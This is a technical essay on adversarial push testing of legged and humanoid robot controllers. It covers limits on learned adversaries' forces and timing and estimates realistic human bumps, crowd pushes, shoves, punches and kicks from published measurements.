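Within these limits, no single kind of attack made the robot fall, but every combination of two did, and so did all three together. Limits set separately for each kind of disturbance can therefore look safe when the combination isn't. A limit on size does not determine how often such disturbances coincide by chance.

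The combined attacks made the robot fall, which proves that harmful sequences exist. The failure of the single attacks is weaker evidence, because the adversary may have searched badly. For example, when Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary for lowering the controller's training score instead of for making the robot fall, it learned to disrupt the robot's walking but caused no falls.

The team ran all the force attacks in simulation because it could not apply the chosen forces accurately to a real robot. The hardware test used only false orientation readings and altered commands. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the real ANYmal lost its balance, and the team stopped the test just before the robot hit the ground. With errors of up to 2°, it stayed up, as it had in simulation. But the 2° test used a scaled-down version of the existing attack, and an adversary trained from the start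 with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that works.

Some attacks had more than one stage. On stairs in simulation, the adversary first turned the robot into a vulnerable position near the edge, then toppled it. The disturbances in both stages stayed within their limits, and a test that applies disturbances in isolation would be unlikely to reproduce this sequence.

Retraining again helped. After the team exposed the controller to the learned adversary in 5% of training runs, newly trained adversaries failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The controller's ability to follow commands hardly changed. The budget was therefore useful for finding and repairing a weakness, whether or not any robot would meet that exact sequence outside the laboratory.

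### Why an adversary jumps between extremes

Without further restrictions, the adversary adopted a bang-bang strategy, switching between maximum force in opposite directions. At any moment, one direction of force does the most harm, and more force in that direction generally does more harm. Nothing penalizes the adversary for using more force, so it uses the maximum. When the robot sways the other way, the most harmful direction reverses, and the force reverses within a single step.

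The learning method may also make attacks jumpy. In a range of simulated tasks, *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) found that learned controllers limited to extreme actions could compete with ones free to choose any value, and that extreme actions help a learner explore. So when a learned attack is jumpy, a smoother one might also work.

A person cannot reverse a 100 N push in 0.02 s, and the ETH recording shows that real orientation errors don't keep flipping between positive and negative. The team therefore added a smoothing term to the adversary's training, a penalty of

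$$\lambda \prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_\infty,$$

where $W_i$ contains the weights of the network's $i$-th layer, $\lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$ measures how strongly that layer can amplify its input, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. For the type of network they use, the product is an upper bound on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the bound were 200 N per radian of tilt, then a change in tilt of 0.1 radians could alter the force by at most 20 N.

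The penalty discourages abrupt changes in force but does not forbid them. It measures those changes against changes in the robot's state, not against time, so the force may still change quickly when the robot moves quickly. The cap on changes in force, a tenth of the maximum per step, is a firm limit in time, but Shi and colleagues state it only for the experiment with combined disturbances, not for the 100 N pushes. Neither restriction limits the total push, since an adversary can hold full force for a minute without any abrupt change.

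### What the pushes add up to

Shi and colleagues limit the push on the body to 100 N at each moment, but impulse grows for as long as the force continues, so a one-second push can deliver 100 N·s. On a 50 kg robot, that changes the velocity by 2 m/s, before accounting for the legs' response. Full force along both axes comes to 141 N, which changes the velocity by 2.8 m/s after a second. Shi and colleagues describe their attacks as low in magnitude and the weaknesses as subtle, which is fair for errors of 3° and forces of 15 N on the feet but harder to accept for pushes on the body.

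Lee and colleagues put the impulse of their 3.0 m/s test push on a simulated G1 at 99 N·s. The ram's punch-like blow to Digit carried 26.4 kg·m/s, which a force of 100 N delivers in just over a quarter of a second. A force limit that seems low therefore allows several times the impulse of a hard blow within about a second, although the robot has longer to respond.

A cap on the rate of change barely reduces the total impulse of a sustained push. If the ETH cap of a tenth per step applied to a 100 N push, the force would take 0.2 s to build up, and the impulse after one second would be 91 N·s instead of 100 N·s. The cap would weaken rapid shaking much more. Reversing the force from 100 N one way to 100 N the other would take 0.4 s, so an adversary shaking the robot back and forth 2.5 times a second could reach only about 50 N in each direction.

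But total impulse can't be the whole explanation for the falls, because a constant push never toppled the robot in the conventional tests. The legs can brace against a force that stays the same. What the adversary adds is timing. As a rough model, imagine that the controller pulls the body back like a spring with some damping. A steady force $F$ shifts the body by some distance $x$. If the same force reverses in time with the body's natural sway, the sway builds up to about

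$$\frac{2}{\pi \zeta}\,x,$$

where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the sway dies out. With $\zeta = 0.2$, the body swings about 3.2 times as far as under the steady force. Pushing from one side only and letting go at the right moments still gets about twice as far. Walking is more complicated than a spring, but this is the way a small child can get a heavy swing moving.

Random pushes rarely build up in either of these ways. If a simulator draws a new horizontal force of up to 100 N in a random direction 50 times a second, most of the pushes cancel out. The net impulse after a second is typically about 8 N·s, a twelfth of the impulse from a steady 100 N push. That probably explains part of the result by Long and colleagues, whose conventionally trained controller had been exposed to large forces but hardly ever to forces that added up to a large impulse.

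Forces also add up across the body. If the ETH limit of 15 N applies to each foot separately, four feet can receive a total of 60 N in one direction.

Research on attacks often uses limits per step, partly because they make attack methods easier to compare. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same limit, 0.125, to every method in runs of up to 400 control steps over four seconds. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that a robot would encounter the sequence of errors that results when a method uses the full limit at every step, as it may.

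### A smoother attack can be a stronger one

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied limits on change directly. They object to adversaries that can make the wind blow hard from one direction and then, a moment later, from the opposite one. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, their adversary has to satisfy two conditions:

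$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

The first condition caps the size of the disturbance at $\varepsilon$, and the second caps its change between steps at $\bar{\varepsilon}$. Once $\bar{\varepsilon}$ reaches $2\varepsilon$, the second condition has no effect, because the largest possible change is a full reversal, which is $2\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues mostly set $\bar{\varepsilon}$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$, so a full reversal takes at least ten steps, and the ETH cap is twice as strict.

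They tested controllers for five simulated bodies, including a humanoid, by disturbing sensor readings or motor commands. A controller trained to resist worst-case attacks kept its balance against an unrestricted adversary but tended to fall to one side against the smoother adversary, which kept disturbing it in the same direction. It had learned to cope with rapidly alternating disturbances but had not encountered a steady bias.

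In one comparison, the attack that the adversary found even became weaker as Liang and colleagues relaxed the cap on change. The best possible attack cannot have weakened, because a looser cap still allows every sequence that the tighter one did. Liang and colleagues explain that the tighter cap gave the adversary fewer sequences to search and steered it towards effective ones. Adding a realistic cap on change may therefore expose more falls, and a controller may still be vulnerable even if the adversary finds no falls under a loose cap.

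### Limits on the whole sequence

Adding five further limits to the limit on each push would mostly limit the total disturbance to the robot. For each of the five, the question is whether a person or a machine could carry out the sequence of pushes.

**Total impulse.** The limit should cover every window of some length $W$, whenever it starts:

$$\int_t^{t+W} \lvert F(s) \rvert \, ds \le J_{\max}.$$

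A limit on total impulse has to count the size of the force regardless of direction, because otherwise a push to the left and an equal push to the right would cancel out and use none of the budget. With a cap of 30 N·s in any one second, an adversary limited to 100 N could push at full strength for 0.3 s of that second. A person can shove a robot for that long, but can also lean on it for a minute, and a door closer or a conveyor belt can press on it for even longer. The budget therefore needs a separate limit, in newtons, for steady forces, and the adversary should have little freedom to vary them.

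In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) compared a limit on the disturbance at each step with a limit on the total over a window of steps. Their adversaries disturbed motor commands, not the body. The adversary with the per-step limit chose the most harmful disturbance at each step without looking ahead. The one with the total limit planned over the window, used more of its total at vulnerable moments and subtracted what it had used. For the same total disturbance, the adversary that planned ahead did significantly more damage. A fixed total therefore limits the amount of disturbance but still lets the adversary concentrate it at the moments when the agent is vulnerable.

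In their scheme, the allowance renews when each window ends, so an adversary could use its full allowance at the end of one window and again at the start of the next. The formula above prevents this because its limit applies to windows starting at any moment.

Long and colleagues penalise the adversary for using force but don't limit the total it can use. Their adversary maximises the harm to the robot's performance minus a penalty $\eta$ for each newton, and it can apply at most 100 N at any step. The penalty discourages wasted force but doesn't stop an attack, because the adversary will keep pushing wherever a newton does more harm than $\eta$.

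*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), a paper on planning under uncertainty, proposed limiting the number of times a system may deviate from its normal behaviour, to avoid overcautious plans that guard against everything going wrong everywhere. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same idea as a game whose state includes a count of the deviations the adversary has left. When the count runs out, the system behaves normally. Both players in this game can see the count, but a robot that has just been pushed has no way to tell whether another push is coming. A robot test should therefore hide the count from the controller.

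*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent for humanoids. Its adversary decides at each control step whether to attack the Unitree G1, and it can attack only a limited number of steps. It disturbs sensor readings, motor commands and motor torques, but doesn't push the robot. In one demonstration, it did nothing on flat ground, then attacked for a few control steps as the robot reached the stairs, and the robot fell. Controllers trained on random variation succeeded in 94.4% of simulated runs under random disturbances, but in none under the learned attack with the same limits on disturbance size.

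In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace the budget with a penalty for each attacked step, so a particular run can still exceed the budget. Counting steps also differs from counting pushes, because fifty attacked steps could be a single push lasting a second or fifty separate taps, which would affect the robot very differently. A budget for pushes should count each contact, from first touch to release, as one push.

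**Minimum interval.** A limit on the number of pushes allows ten in two seconds as well as ten in an hour, so a test also needs a minimum interval between pushes. Long and colleagues applied timed pushes of 150 N for half a second each, four seconds apart, which gave a good controller time to recover between them. To push again, a person has to draw back a hand and regain their own footing. To push from the opposite side, they also have to walk round the robot, unless there is a second person or the first has a grip on it. A trolley has to reverse before it can hit the robot again. The interval should therefore depend on who or what delivers the next push and on its direction.

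An adversary in simulation can respond to the robot's state in the same control step. A person who sees the robot stagger and then pushes it needs something like a quarter of a second, or about 12 control steps. A tester can reproduce this delay by giving the adversary only observations at least that old. The ETH adversary that matched the volunteers could act only five times a second, but each choice could still use current information. A regular walk is easy to anticipate, so even with a delay, someone who has watched a few steps could time a shove to the next one. A swinging door cannot react, so it will hit the robot at a bad moment only by chance.

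The adversaries described here have much more information than a bystander, who can see the robot's posture and footsteps but not its joint speeds or next motor command. The ETH adversary normally receives the same joint data as the controller. The one by Zhang and colleagues also receives information that the controller lacks, such as the robot's true speed. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues assume access to the controller's network and a copy of its simulator.

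An adversary may be able to time its attacks from the robot's footsteps alone. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined learned attacks on the sensor readings of four-legged robots, including ANYmal. The attacks concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, and they came in a regular rhythm that may follow the robot's steps. The ETH adversary without joint data still needed only 1.38 s. Withholding hidden information from the adversary is a sensible restriction, but it can't be relied on to make the attacks harmless.

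A learned adversary also gains knowledge through practice. It fails many times in simulation before it finds a sequence that works, whereas the volunteers had only five minutes. Most people who shove a robot will be trying it for the first time. But if a popular model runs the same controller in thousands of places, one person could discover a trick and others could copy it from a video.

Recent humanoid tests include parts of such a budget. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, pushed a simulated G1 with 250 N for 0.2 s, which fixes the impulse at 50 N·s, and Lee and colleagues give their pushes as both an impulse and a velocity change. In both tests, the researchers chose the pushes, and no adversary planned a sequence. Zhang and colleagues use such an adversary and limit how many steps it can attack, but it does not push the robot, and they set no minimum interval or reaction delay.

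Until adversaries have such limits, testers can check a sequence the search has found by replaying it many times, shifting each push by up to a tenth of a second and varying its direction and strength as much as a human hand would. If the robot still falls in most replays, a person might well cause the same fall. If it falls only when every push arrives at exactly the right step, the controller has a real weakness, but a bystander is unlikely to trigger it with that sequence.

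## Accidental bumps and jostling: what has been measured

For a disturbance budget to be plausible, its limits on the size, total and spacing of pushes must be based on contacts that really occur. The least hostile contacts are accidental, such as when somebody looking at a phone walks into the robot or a queue closes up behind it. Very few direct measurements have been made on humanoids, but basic mechanics gives a first estimate, and crowd researchers have measured similar contacts between people.

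### What a walking person delivers

Suppose a person of mass $m_1$ walks at speed $v$ into a robot of mass $m_2$ that is standing still. If the contact is short, the floor has little time to act, and the two bodies keep their combined momentum:

$$m_1 v = m_1 v_1' + m_2 v_2',$$

where $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ are the speeds of the person and the robot afterwards. How fast they separate depends on how much they bounce. The coefficient of restitution $e$ is the speed of separation divided by the speed of approach, so $v_2' - v_1' = e v$. It is 0 if the two move on together and 1 for a perfect bounce. Solving the two equations for $v_2'$ and multiplying by the robot's mass gives the impulse:

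$$J = (1+e)\,v\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

If a 75 kg person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s walks into a 35 kg robot such as the G1 and they don't rebound, the impulse is 33 N·s, which changes the robot's velocity by 0.95 m/s. This is slightly more than the hardest push in Liu's simulations, 30 N·s, from which the G1 recovered only 68% of the time. An ordinary accidental bump from a person can therefore be a serious test for a small humanoid.

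A slow brush at 0.35 m/s delivers only 8 N·s and changes the robot's velocity by 0.24 m/s. If the robot is also walking, $v$ is the closing speed. A robot walking at 0.8 m/s that collides with a person walking toward it at 1.4 m/s receives 52 N·s, which sends it backward at 0.7 m/s.

Rebound makes a large difference. *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd* (Wang, Shen and Weng, 2023) uses the same formula for collisions between upright people and assumes that $e$ is 0.8. That would raise the walking bump to 60 N·s and 1.7 m/s, and the slow brush to 15 N·s. The value looks high for soft bodies in clothes, because it implies that if one 75 kg person walked into another, the walker would almost stop and the other would move off at 1.26 m/s. It might be more realistic when the walker pushes off with both hands.

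The formula also leaves out several things that can change the answer in either direction:

- Muscle action. The walker's legs go on driving forward, and the hands may come up. A 100 N push lasting 0.2 s while the person regains balance adds 20 N·s.
- Glancing contact. Apart from friction, only the part of the velocity that points into the robot counts, so a bump 60 degrees off head-on delivers half the impulse. A hit on one shoulder also spends some of its effect on turning the robot.
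- Braking before contact. Impulse is proportional to speed, so somebody who notices the robot late and slows to 0.7 m/s halves it.
- Loss of balance. A person who is already toppling gains momentum from gravity. Wang and colleagues report that the impulse passed from one person to the next in a queue can grow or shrink, because the people's posture changes.

The figure of 33 N·s is therefore a reasonable starting value for an inattentive adult. It is neither an upper bound nor an average.

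### Trolleys, doors and carried loads

A robot in a shop or warehouse will also meet moving objects, but measurements of these collisions are harder to find. *A literature review of contacting force measurement methods for pedestrian crowds* (Zhao, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) mentions pushes from vehicles and objects as a cause of crowd accidents. However, the experiments it tabulates concern people pressing on one another, on walls and on doorjambs, or being pushed by an experimenter. Without measurements of a trolley hitting a humanoid, the estimates below use the two-body formula. They assume the masses and speeds shown, a standing 35 kg robot and no rebound.

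| Collision | Impulse | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 75 kg, slow brush at 0.35 m/s | 8 N·s | 0.24 m/s |
| Edge of a 40 kg swinging door at 1 m/s | 10 N·s | 0.28 m/s |
| Loaded trolley, 60 kg, rolling freely at 1.2 m/s | 27 N·s | 0.76 m/s |
| The same trolley, gripped firmly by a 75 kg adult | 33 N·s | 0.95 m/s |
| Adult, 75 kg, walking at 1.4 m/s | 33 N·s | 0.95 m/s |
| The same adult with a 15 kg box | 35 N·s | 1.0 m/s |
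| Child, 25 kg, running at 3 m/s | 44 N·s | 1.25 m/s |

The door's impulse is small because the effective mass of a uniform hinged door at its outer edge is only a third of its total mass. If a door closer keeps pushing after the impact, the separate limit on steady force applies.

Extra mass raises the impulse less than extra speed does. The box makes the adult 20% heavier but raises the impulse by only 6%, while the running child delivers a larger impulse than the walking adult. However heavy the object is, a single short collision cannot change the velocity of a free robot by more than $(1+e)$ times the closing speed. The upper limit of a budget for accidental bumps therefore depends mainly on how fast people and vehicles move in the building. To cause the 3.0 m/s velocity change in the tests by Lee and colleagues, a 75 kg person would have to run into a G1 at 4.4 m/s without rebound.

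Impulse doesn't fully measure the danger from objects, though. The corner of a box concentrates force on a small patch of the robot's shell, and a trolley strikes low and can stop a foot from landing where the controller needs it.

### Pushing people in a row

The most useful measurements of jostling come from the Jülich research centre in Germany. In *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people*, Feldmann and Adrian (2023) stood five volunteers in a queue on martial-arts mats and hung a punching bag horizontally from the ceiling behind the last one. An experimenter swung the bag by hand into that person's back at shoulder height. A pressure pad on the bag measured the push, and motion-capture suits recorded how the volunteers moved.

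The researchers varied the strength of the push, the position of the volunteers' arms and the distance between people (none, an elbow's length or an arm's length). In some trials the front person faced a wall. The researchers analysed 97 pushes on eight people.

With no gap between them, all five people moved forward however light the push was. The whole row moved once the impulse exceeded about 75 N·s at elbow distance, or about 90 N·s at arm distance. Without a wall, the distance from the first person's starting place to where the last affected person regained balance rose steadily with impulse up to about 110 N·s, then levelled off at around 3 m.

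These thresholds are the impulses that an experimenter had to apply to set five people moving, not the strength of a typical push in a queue. Feldmann and Adrian did not measure how often similar pushes happen at a concert or a bus stop. They did show that a person can deliver more than 75 N·s through a padded surface to another person's back, which is over twice the estimate for a walking bump.

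The same swing would not necessarily give a robot the same impulse as a person. The measured impulse depends partly on how much the target resists, and Feldmann and Adrian suggest that it rises when the first person is already touching the second. If the experimenter and bag behaved like a 75 kg moving mass, a swing that gave 75 N·s to a 75 kg person would give about 48 N·s to a 35 kg robot. An experimenter who keeps pushing until the target moves would deliver more.

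The experimenter had practised "weak", "medium" and "strong" pushes on four people beforehand, but the measured impulses varied about as much within each category as between categories. The experimenter may also have unknowingly pushed more gently when a wall made injury more likely. Feldmann and Adrian therefore used the measured impulses instead of the labels. For the same reason, a report that a robot withstood a "strong shove" in a demonstration is poor evidence of how large the impulse was.

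The pad took only 34 readings a second, so a push lasting 0.1 s would yield three or four readings, and the peak of a hard knock could fall between two of them. It recorded only force at right angles to its surface, which leaves out any drag along the back. Its accuracy was 5% at full scale, and its calibrated range began at 0.14 N per square centimetre. That pressure across the whole pad would total 90 N, so the pad could miss part of a soft, broad contact.

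Volunteers rated elbow distance as the most dangerous, and the strongest impulses on the wall often came from those trials. Feldmann and Adrian suggest that people at this distance have room to pick up speed but not enough to take a proper step before hitting the person in front. A person who falls against a robot in a queue may therefore hit it faster from half a metre away than from directly behind it. We can't use the wall readings to estimate the impulse of that collision, because they came from a second type of sensor and because contact with the wall sometimes lasted several seconds, so leaning inflated the total.

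### Longer rows and wider groups

*Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds* (Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes, 2024) reports a larger repeat of the experiment, with 84 pushes on rows of 20 people and 144 on groups of 20 to 36. On average the push died down along the row, though in some trials it passed through all 20 people, and in a few it seemed to intensify. When people stood in a staggered pattern, each behind the gap between two others, the push spread sideways, and more people moved but each moved less.

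In a crowd, a robot directly in front of the person who shoves therefore takes the full impulse, while one several places further on usually gets a weaker push, and gets it later. In the five-person rows, a 75 N·s push travelled at about 2 m/s when people had their arms down and 2.8 m/s when they held them up, so it took a third to half a second to cover a metre. A robot that can sense what is behind it could in principle use that time to brace.

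To test whether warning people made a difference, the researchers also announced some pushes and delivered others after a random wait, while the volunteers recited the alphabet backwards. Warning had no significant effect on how fast or how far the push travelled. The researchers did not measure whether warning reduces the risk of falling, so this result doesn't justify telling a robot's controller that a push is coming.

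The smaller experiment found that the gap between people did not affect the speed of the push, but the larger one found that it did. In the larger experiment, each extra newton-second also raised the speed over the first five people by only half as much as in the smaller one. These results differed even though the same laboratory used the same method, so figures from a single series of pushes need a wide margin of error. Both series tested only pushes from behind, whereas people in a real crowd also bump into a robot from the side and the front.

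### Forces in dense crowds

Other experiments measure force instead of impulse. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually do this with pressure pads. Pads on a moving body can be unreliable. In *Pedestrian Crowd Management Experiments* (2023), two participants wore T-shirts with sensors on the back and upper arms, but the sensors recorded nothing.

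Zhao and colleagues collect the results of more successful attempts. An experimenter wearing a sensor-covered garment recorded forces of up to about 90 N on the Beijing underground at rush hour. In a bottleneck experiment, the peak was similar and lasted a tenth of a second, giving an impulse of about 9 N·s, close to that of the slow brush. In tests of people packed together, the force rose from 78 N to 506 N as the share of space filled by bodies rose from 57% to 87%. Contact forces between moving people ranged from 300 N at 0.2 m/s to 1,400 N at 1.2 m/s.

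Contact forces in a crowd often squeeze a person from opposite sides, so these high figures are not directly comparable with the pushes in robot tests. Wang and colleagues separate the force that compresses a person from the net force that moves them, because the first can be large while the second is zero. A robot with 500 N on its back and 500 N on its chest might crack a panel, but it would not be pushed over. If the people in front suddenly moved away, the 500 N from behind would be unopposed. Even an unopposed 90 N could topple the 50 kg robot in the earlier example, which would tip under a steady 49 N at a height of 1 m unless it leaned or stepped.

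The 1,400 N figure probably describes a very short contact. If one 75 kg person walked into another at 1.2 m/s without rebound, the impulse would be 45 N·s, and a force that rose smoothly to 1,400 N and fell again would deliver it in about 0.05 s. Applying 1,400 N for half a second in a simulator would deliver 700 N·s, about fifteen times the impulse of that collision.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment used sudden pushes, which are closer to what a robot test needs. They report impulses of 10 to 90 N·s, with peak forces above 200 N. The distance people needed to absorb a push grew in proportion to the impulse and was about 1.15 m at 50 N·s. A robot that recovers by stepping may need similar room, so it could recover from a bump in an open lobby but not from the same bump in a crowded aisle.

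The figures in this review are good enough for the order of magnitude, but anyone who sets a limit from them should check the original experiments. The review gives 90 N·s as the highest impulse in the five-person Jülich rows, although Feldmann and Adrian plot results above 110 N·s and use 90 N·s as the threshold for arm distance. For another queue experiment, it links higher collision forces with shorter gaps in one passage and with longer gaps in another.

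### A collision without a measurement

On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot collided with an elderly spectator at a demonstration in a shopping mall in Chengdu, China, and both fell. According to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, citing Chinese and Korean media, witnesses said the spectator collided with the approaching robot while trying to get out of its way. The spectator went to hospital, and the organisers stopped the show. Nobody publicly named the robot's manufacturer.

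The case is good evidence that a person and a walking humanoid can knock each other down by accident, but it provides no number for a budget. For a 65 kg spectator, a 35 kg robot and a closing speed of 1 m/s, the formula gives an impulse of 23 N·s without rebound, which would change the robot's velocity by 0.65 m/s and the spectator's by 0.35 m/s. Each input is a guess, and doubling the robot's mass would change the answer considerably. It is also unclear whether the contact toppled the robot or the robot was already losing its balance.

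The OECD incident database entry *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* attributes the injury to a malfunction, but its text is AI-generated and cites no measurement. The witnesses' account is equally consistent with a robot that was working normally. A recording of the robot's motion in the second before contact could help determine whether it malfunctioned.

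### What a robot could record itself

A humanoid already has most of the sensors needed for such a recording. Joint sensors measure angles and speeds, motor currents indicate torques, and an inertial sensor in the body measures rotation and acceleration. Software can combine these readings with a model of the robot's masses to estimate outside forces, even if the robot has no touch sensors.

*ADAPT* describes one such method for the G1. The starting point is the robot's equation of motion,

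$$M(q)\,\dot{\nu} + C(q,\nu)\,\nu + g(q) = \tau_m + \tau_e,$$

where $q$ is the robot's pose and $\nu$ its velocities. $M$ contains its masses and inertias, $C$ accounts for the forces that arise when linked parts move together, $g$ is gravity and $\tau_m$ is the effect of the motors. Everything else ends up in $\tau_e$, including shoves, payloads, joint friction and errors in the model. Solving for $\tau_e$ directly would require the acceleration $\dot{\nu}$, which is very noisy. The method therefore tracks momentum, $M(q)\nu$. It predicts how the momentum should change under gravity and the motor torques, and attributes any mismatch to $\tau_e$. Because the calculation covers every joint, it also gives some indication of where a force acts. A pull on the forearm, for example, shows up at the elbow and shoulder.

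The researchers checked the estimate by adding known torques at the waist and in the arms while the robot walked at 0.8 m/s. In simulation, the estimate tracked the torques closely. On the real robot, it showed when each torque began and their relative sizes, but the error was larger, which the researchers attributed to friction and imperfect motor models. The results are encouraging for slow loads, but the test did not compare the estimate with a measured shove to the torso.

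As configured for control, the method would badly distort a bump. The estimate $\hat{\tau}_e$ follows the true value according to

$$\dot{\hat{\tau}}_e = K_o(\tau_e - \hat{\tau}_e),$$

with $K_o$ equal to 3 per second, so after 0.1 s it has covered only 26% of the gap. A filter then removes most of what changes faster than once a second. Together these steps would turn a push of 300 N for 0.1 s into a gentle hump that peaks at about 45 N, roughly 0.4 s after the push began. *ADAPT* acknowledges the delay for sudden pushes, and that the estimate lumps them together with the impacts of the robot's own feet.

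The ground's force on the feet causes a deeper problem, because it is also part of $\tau_e$. If the robot is standing still before a push and again after recovering, the horizontal impulse from the ground has exactly cancelled the impulse from the push, so adding up the estimated horizontal force over the whole recovery gives zero. To measure the push, an investigator has to isolate the brief contact before the feet respond, or subtract the ground forces using sensors in the feet.

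Both problems are easier to handle after the event. If the robot stores its raw readings at full rate, software can later compare the speed of the robot's centre of mass just before and just after contact, without the heavy filtering that a controller needs. An error of 0.1 m/s in that comparison corresponds to 3.5 N·s on a 35 kg robot. This is acceptable for a walking bump, where it is about a tenth of the impulse, but it is over 40% of the impulse of a slow brush. Video would still be needed to show whether a shoulder or a trolley hit the robot, and whether the contact was an accident or a deliberate shove.

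No operator appears to have published such a record from humanoids working among the public. The public mostly sees footage of falls. Asia Business Daily reports that after Xpeng's humanoid Iron toppled over on stage in January 2026, the company responded that the robot had walked normally several times and fallen only once. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Unitree had made no public comment three days after its H2-X lost part of a leg following a failed flip that October. Neither fall involved a bump. The contacts that matter most here are the ones a robot withstands, but companies seem not to report them and nobody films them. Without a count of those contacts and the hours of operation, the rate of bumps cannot be calculated.

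A cheaper first step would be to repeat the Jülich experiment with a humanoid in the row and a faster pressure pad on its back. Researchers could then compare the impulse measured by the pad with the robot's estimate, and operators would know how far to trust their logs.

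## Deliberate shoves, punches and kicks

A person who deliberately shoves a robot can brace both feet, pick the moment and keep pushing after first contact. The formula for a walking bump leaves out these factors, so estimates have to start from measurements of people pushing, punching and kicking. Forensic scientists and combat-sports researchers have made many such measurements, but they used plates and pads as targets rather than robots.

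### Two-handed shoves

The most useful figures for shoves come from research on knife attacks. In *Forces generated in stabbing attacks*, Nolan, Hainsworth and Rutty (2017) had five men and five women push, slap and punch an instrumented plate, to compare the force of a stab with more familiar actions. In a push with both arms, as if to push someone over, the men averaged 372 N (range 108 to 600 N) and the women 199 N (range 66 to 380 N). In a push with the stronger hand, as if opening a door, the men averaged 172 N and the women 104 N.

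Ten volunteers are too few to represent the public, and each decided for themselves what pushing someone over meant. Their different interpretations may explain why, among the men, the hardest push had more than five times the force of the weakest. Nolan and colleagues recorded the force 10,000 times a second, so they could also calculate the impulse of every push, but the paper reports only forces.

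An estimate of the impulse needs an assumption about how long the push lasted and how the force rose and fell. If it followed half a sine wave with peak $F$ and duration $T$, the impulse is

$$J = \frac{2}{\pi} F T.$$

The table applies this to three assumed durations. The longest matches the longest light hand push that Dvir and colleagues measured, but a hard shove could last longer.

| Peak force | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.35 s |
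|---|---|---|---|
| Average for women, 199 N | 13 N·s | 25 N·s | 44 N·s |
| Average for men, 372 N | 24 N·s | 47 N·s | 83 N·s |
| Hardest push by a woman, 380 N | 24 N·s | 48 N·s | 85 N·s |
| Hardest push by a man, 600 N | 38 N·s | 76 N·s | 134 N·s |

The average man's shove would therefore change a 35 kg robot's velocity by 0.7 to 2.4 m/s. A short shove of 0.2 s would change it by 1.35 m/s, only about 40% more than the 0.95 m/s from an accidental bump by a walking person.

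The figure of 134 N·s is doubtful because the man's hands would have to keep up with the robot. A free 35 kg robot would move 0.67 m during that push and reach 3.8 m/s, so he would have to run after it while still pushing at full strength. During the average man's push of the same duration, it would move 0.41 m, a distance his arms can cover. The crowd experiments at Jülich, where an experimenter delivered more than 75 N·s with a swinging punching bag, also suggest that values around 80 N·s are possible.

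### Punches hit hard but briefly

*Biomechanical assessment of various punching techniques* (Adamec, Hofer and colleagues, 2020) measured punches by 29 men and 21 women without regular fight training, who struck a padded force plate on a wall. The results use each person's best of three attempts at each technique. A fist punch with the stronger hand delivered an average impulse of 22.8 N·s for the men, with a range of 10.5 to 37.8 N·s, and 15.1 N·s for the women.

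Training does not always bring a larger impulse. In *Associations between Body Segment Mass and Punch, Front Kick, or Countermovement Jump*, Vagner, Malecek and colleagues (2024) tested 16 male military cadets who had taken close-combat lessons for three years, usually twice a week. Their straight punches averaged 17.2 N·s. In *Biomechanics of the lead straight punch of different level boxers*, elite boxers averaged 24.7 N·s, slightly more than the untrained men. The paper prints the unit as N·ms, apparently by mistake.

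The groups compare very differently on peak force. The average punch peaked at 800 N for the men in Leicester, 1,665 N for the untrained men tested by Adamec and colleagues, and 2,501 N for the cadets. Part of the difference between the last two groups must come from the target, because the untrained men hit an 11 cm thick pad and the cadets hit a 2.5 cm mat. The untrained men's punches also lasted longer, at 27 milliseconds compared with 17 for the cadets.

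Peak force and impulse also depend on the type of blow. The untrained men's open-palm strikes peaked at 2,641 N, well above their fist punches, but delivered less impulse, only 18 N·s. A palm strike should therefore be more likely than a punch to crack a camera, but less likely to upset the robot's balance.

A punch that delivers just over 20 newton-seconds changes the velocity of a 35 kg robot by about 0.6 m/s, which is less than the walking bump does. A punch to the torso is therefore an ordinary balance test with an unusually high peak force. A punch to the head could do more damage, because the head is light and sits on a neck joint, so it takes the blow before the load spreads to the rest of the body.

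### Kicks against a fixed plate

The cadets also kicked a force plate at the height of their midsection, five times each and as hard as they could. They used a front kick, in which the knee comes up and the foot then drives straight forward. The mean impulse was 154.4 N·s, nine times that of their punches, and the mean peak force was 6,310 N.

The kick's impulse, which is the important number for balance, is plausible, but the printed results for the kick contain an error. They give a mean contact time of 120 milliseconds with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 11.6 milliseconds. The interval should contain the mean, so at least one of these is wrong. For the punches and the other arm strikes, dividing the impulse by the contact time gives roughly the average force that Vagner and colleagues report. For the kick, their average force of 3,111 N would require a contact time of 50 milliseconds,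 which matches neither the printed mean nor the interval. Anyone reproducing the kick in a simulator would have to guess its duration or go back to the raw data.

To remove sensor drift, the team filtered out changes slower than five cycles a second. This barely affects a 17-millisecond punch, but it could remove part of a long push with the foot, in which case the true impulse was higher than 154 N·s.

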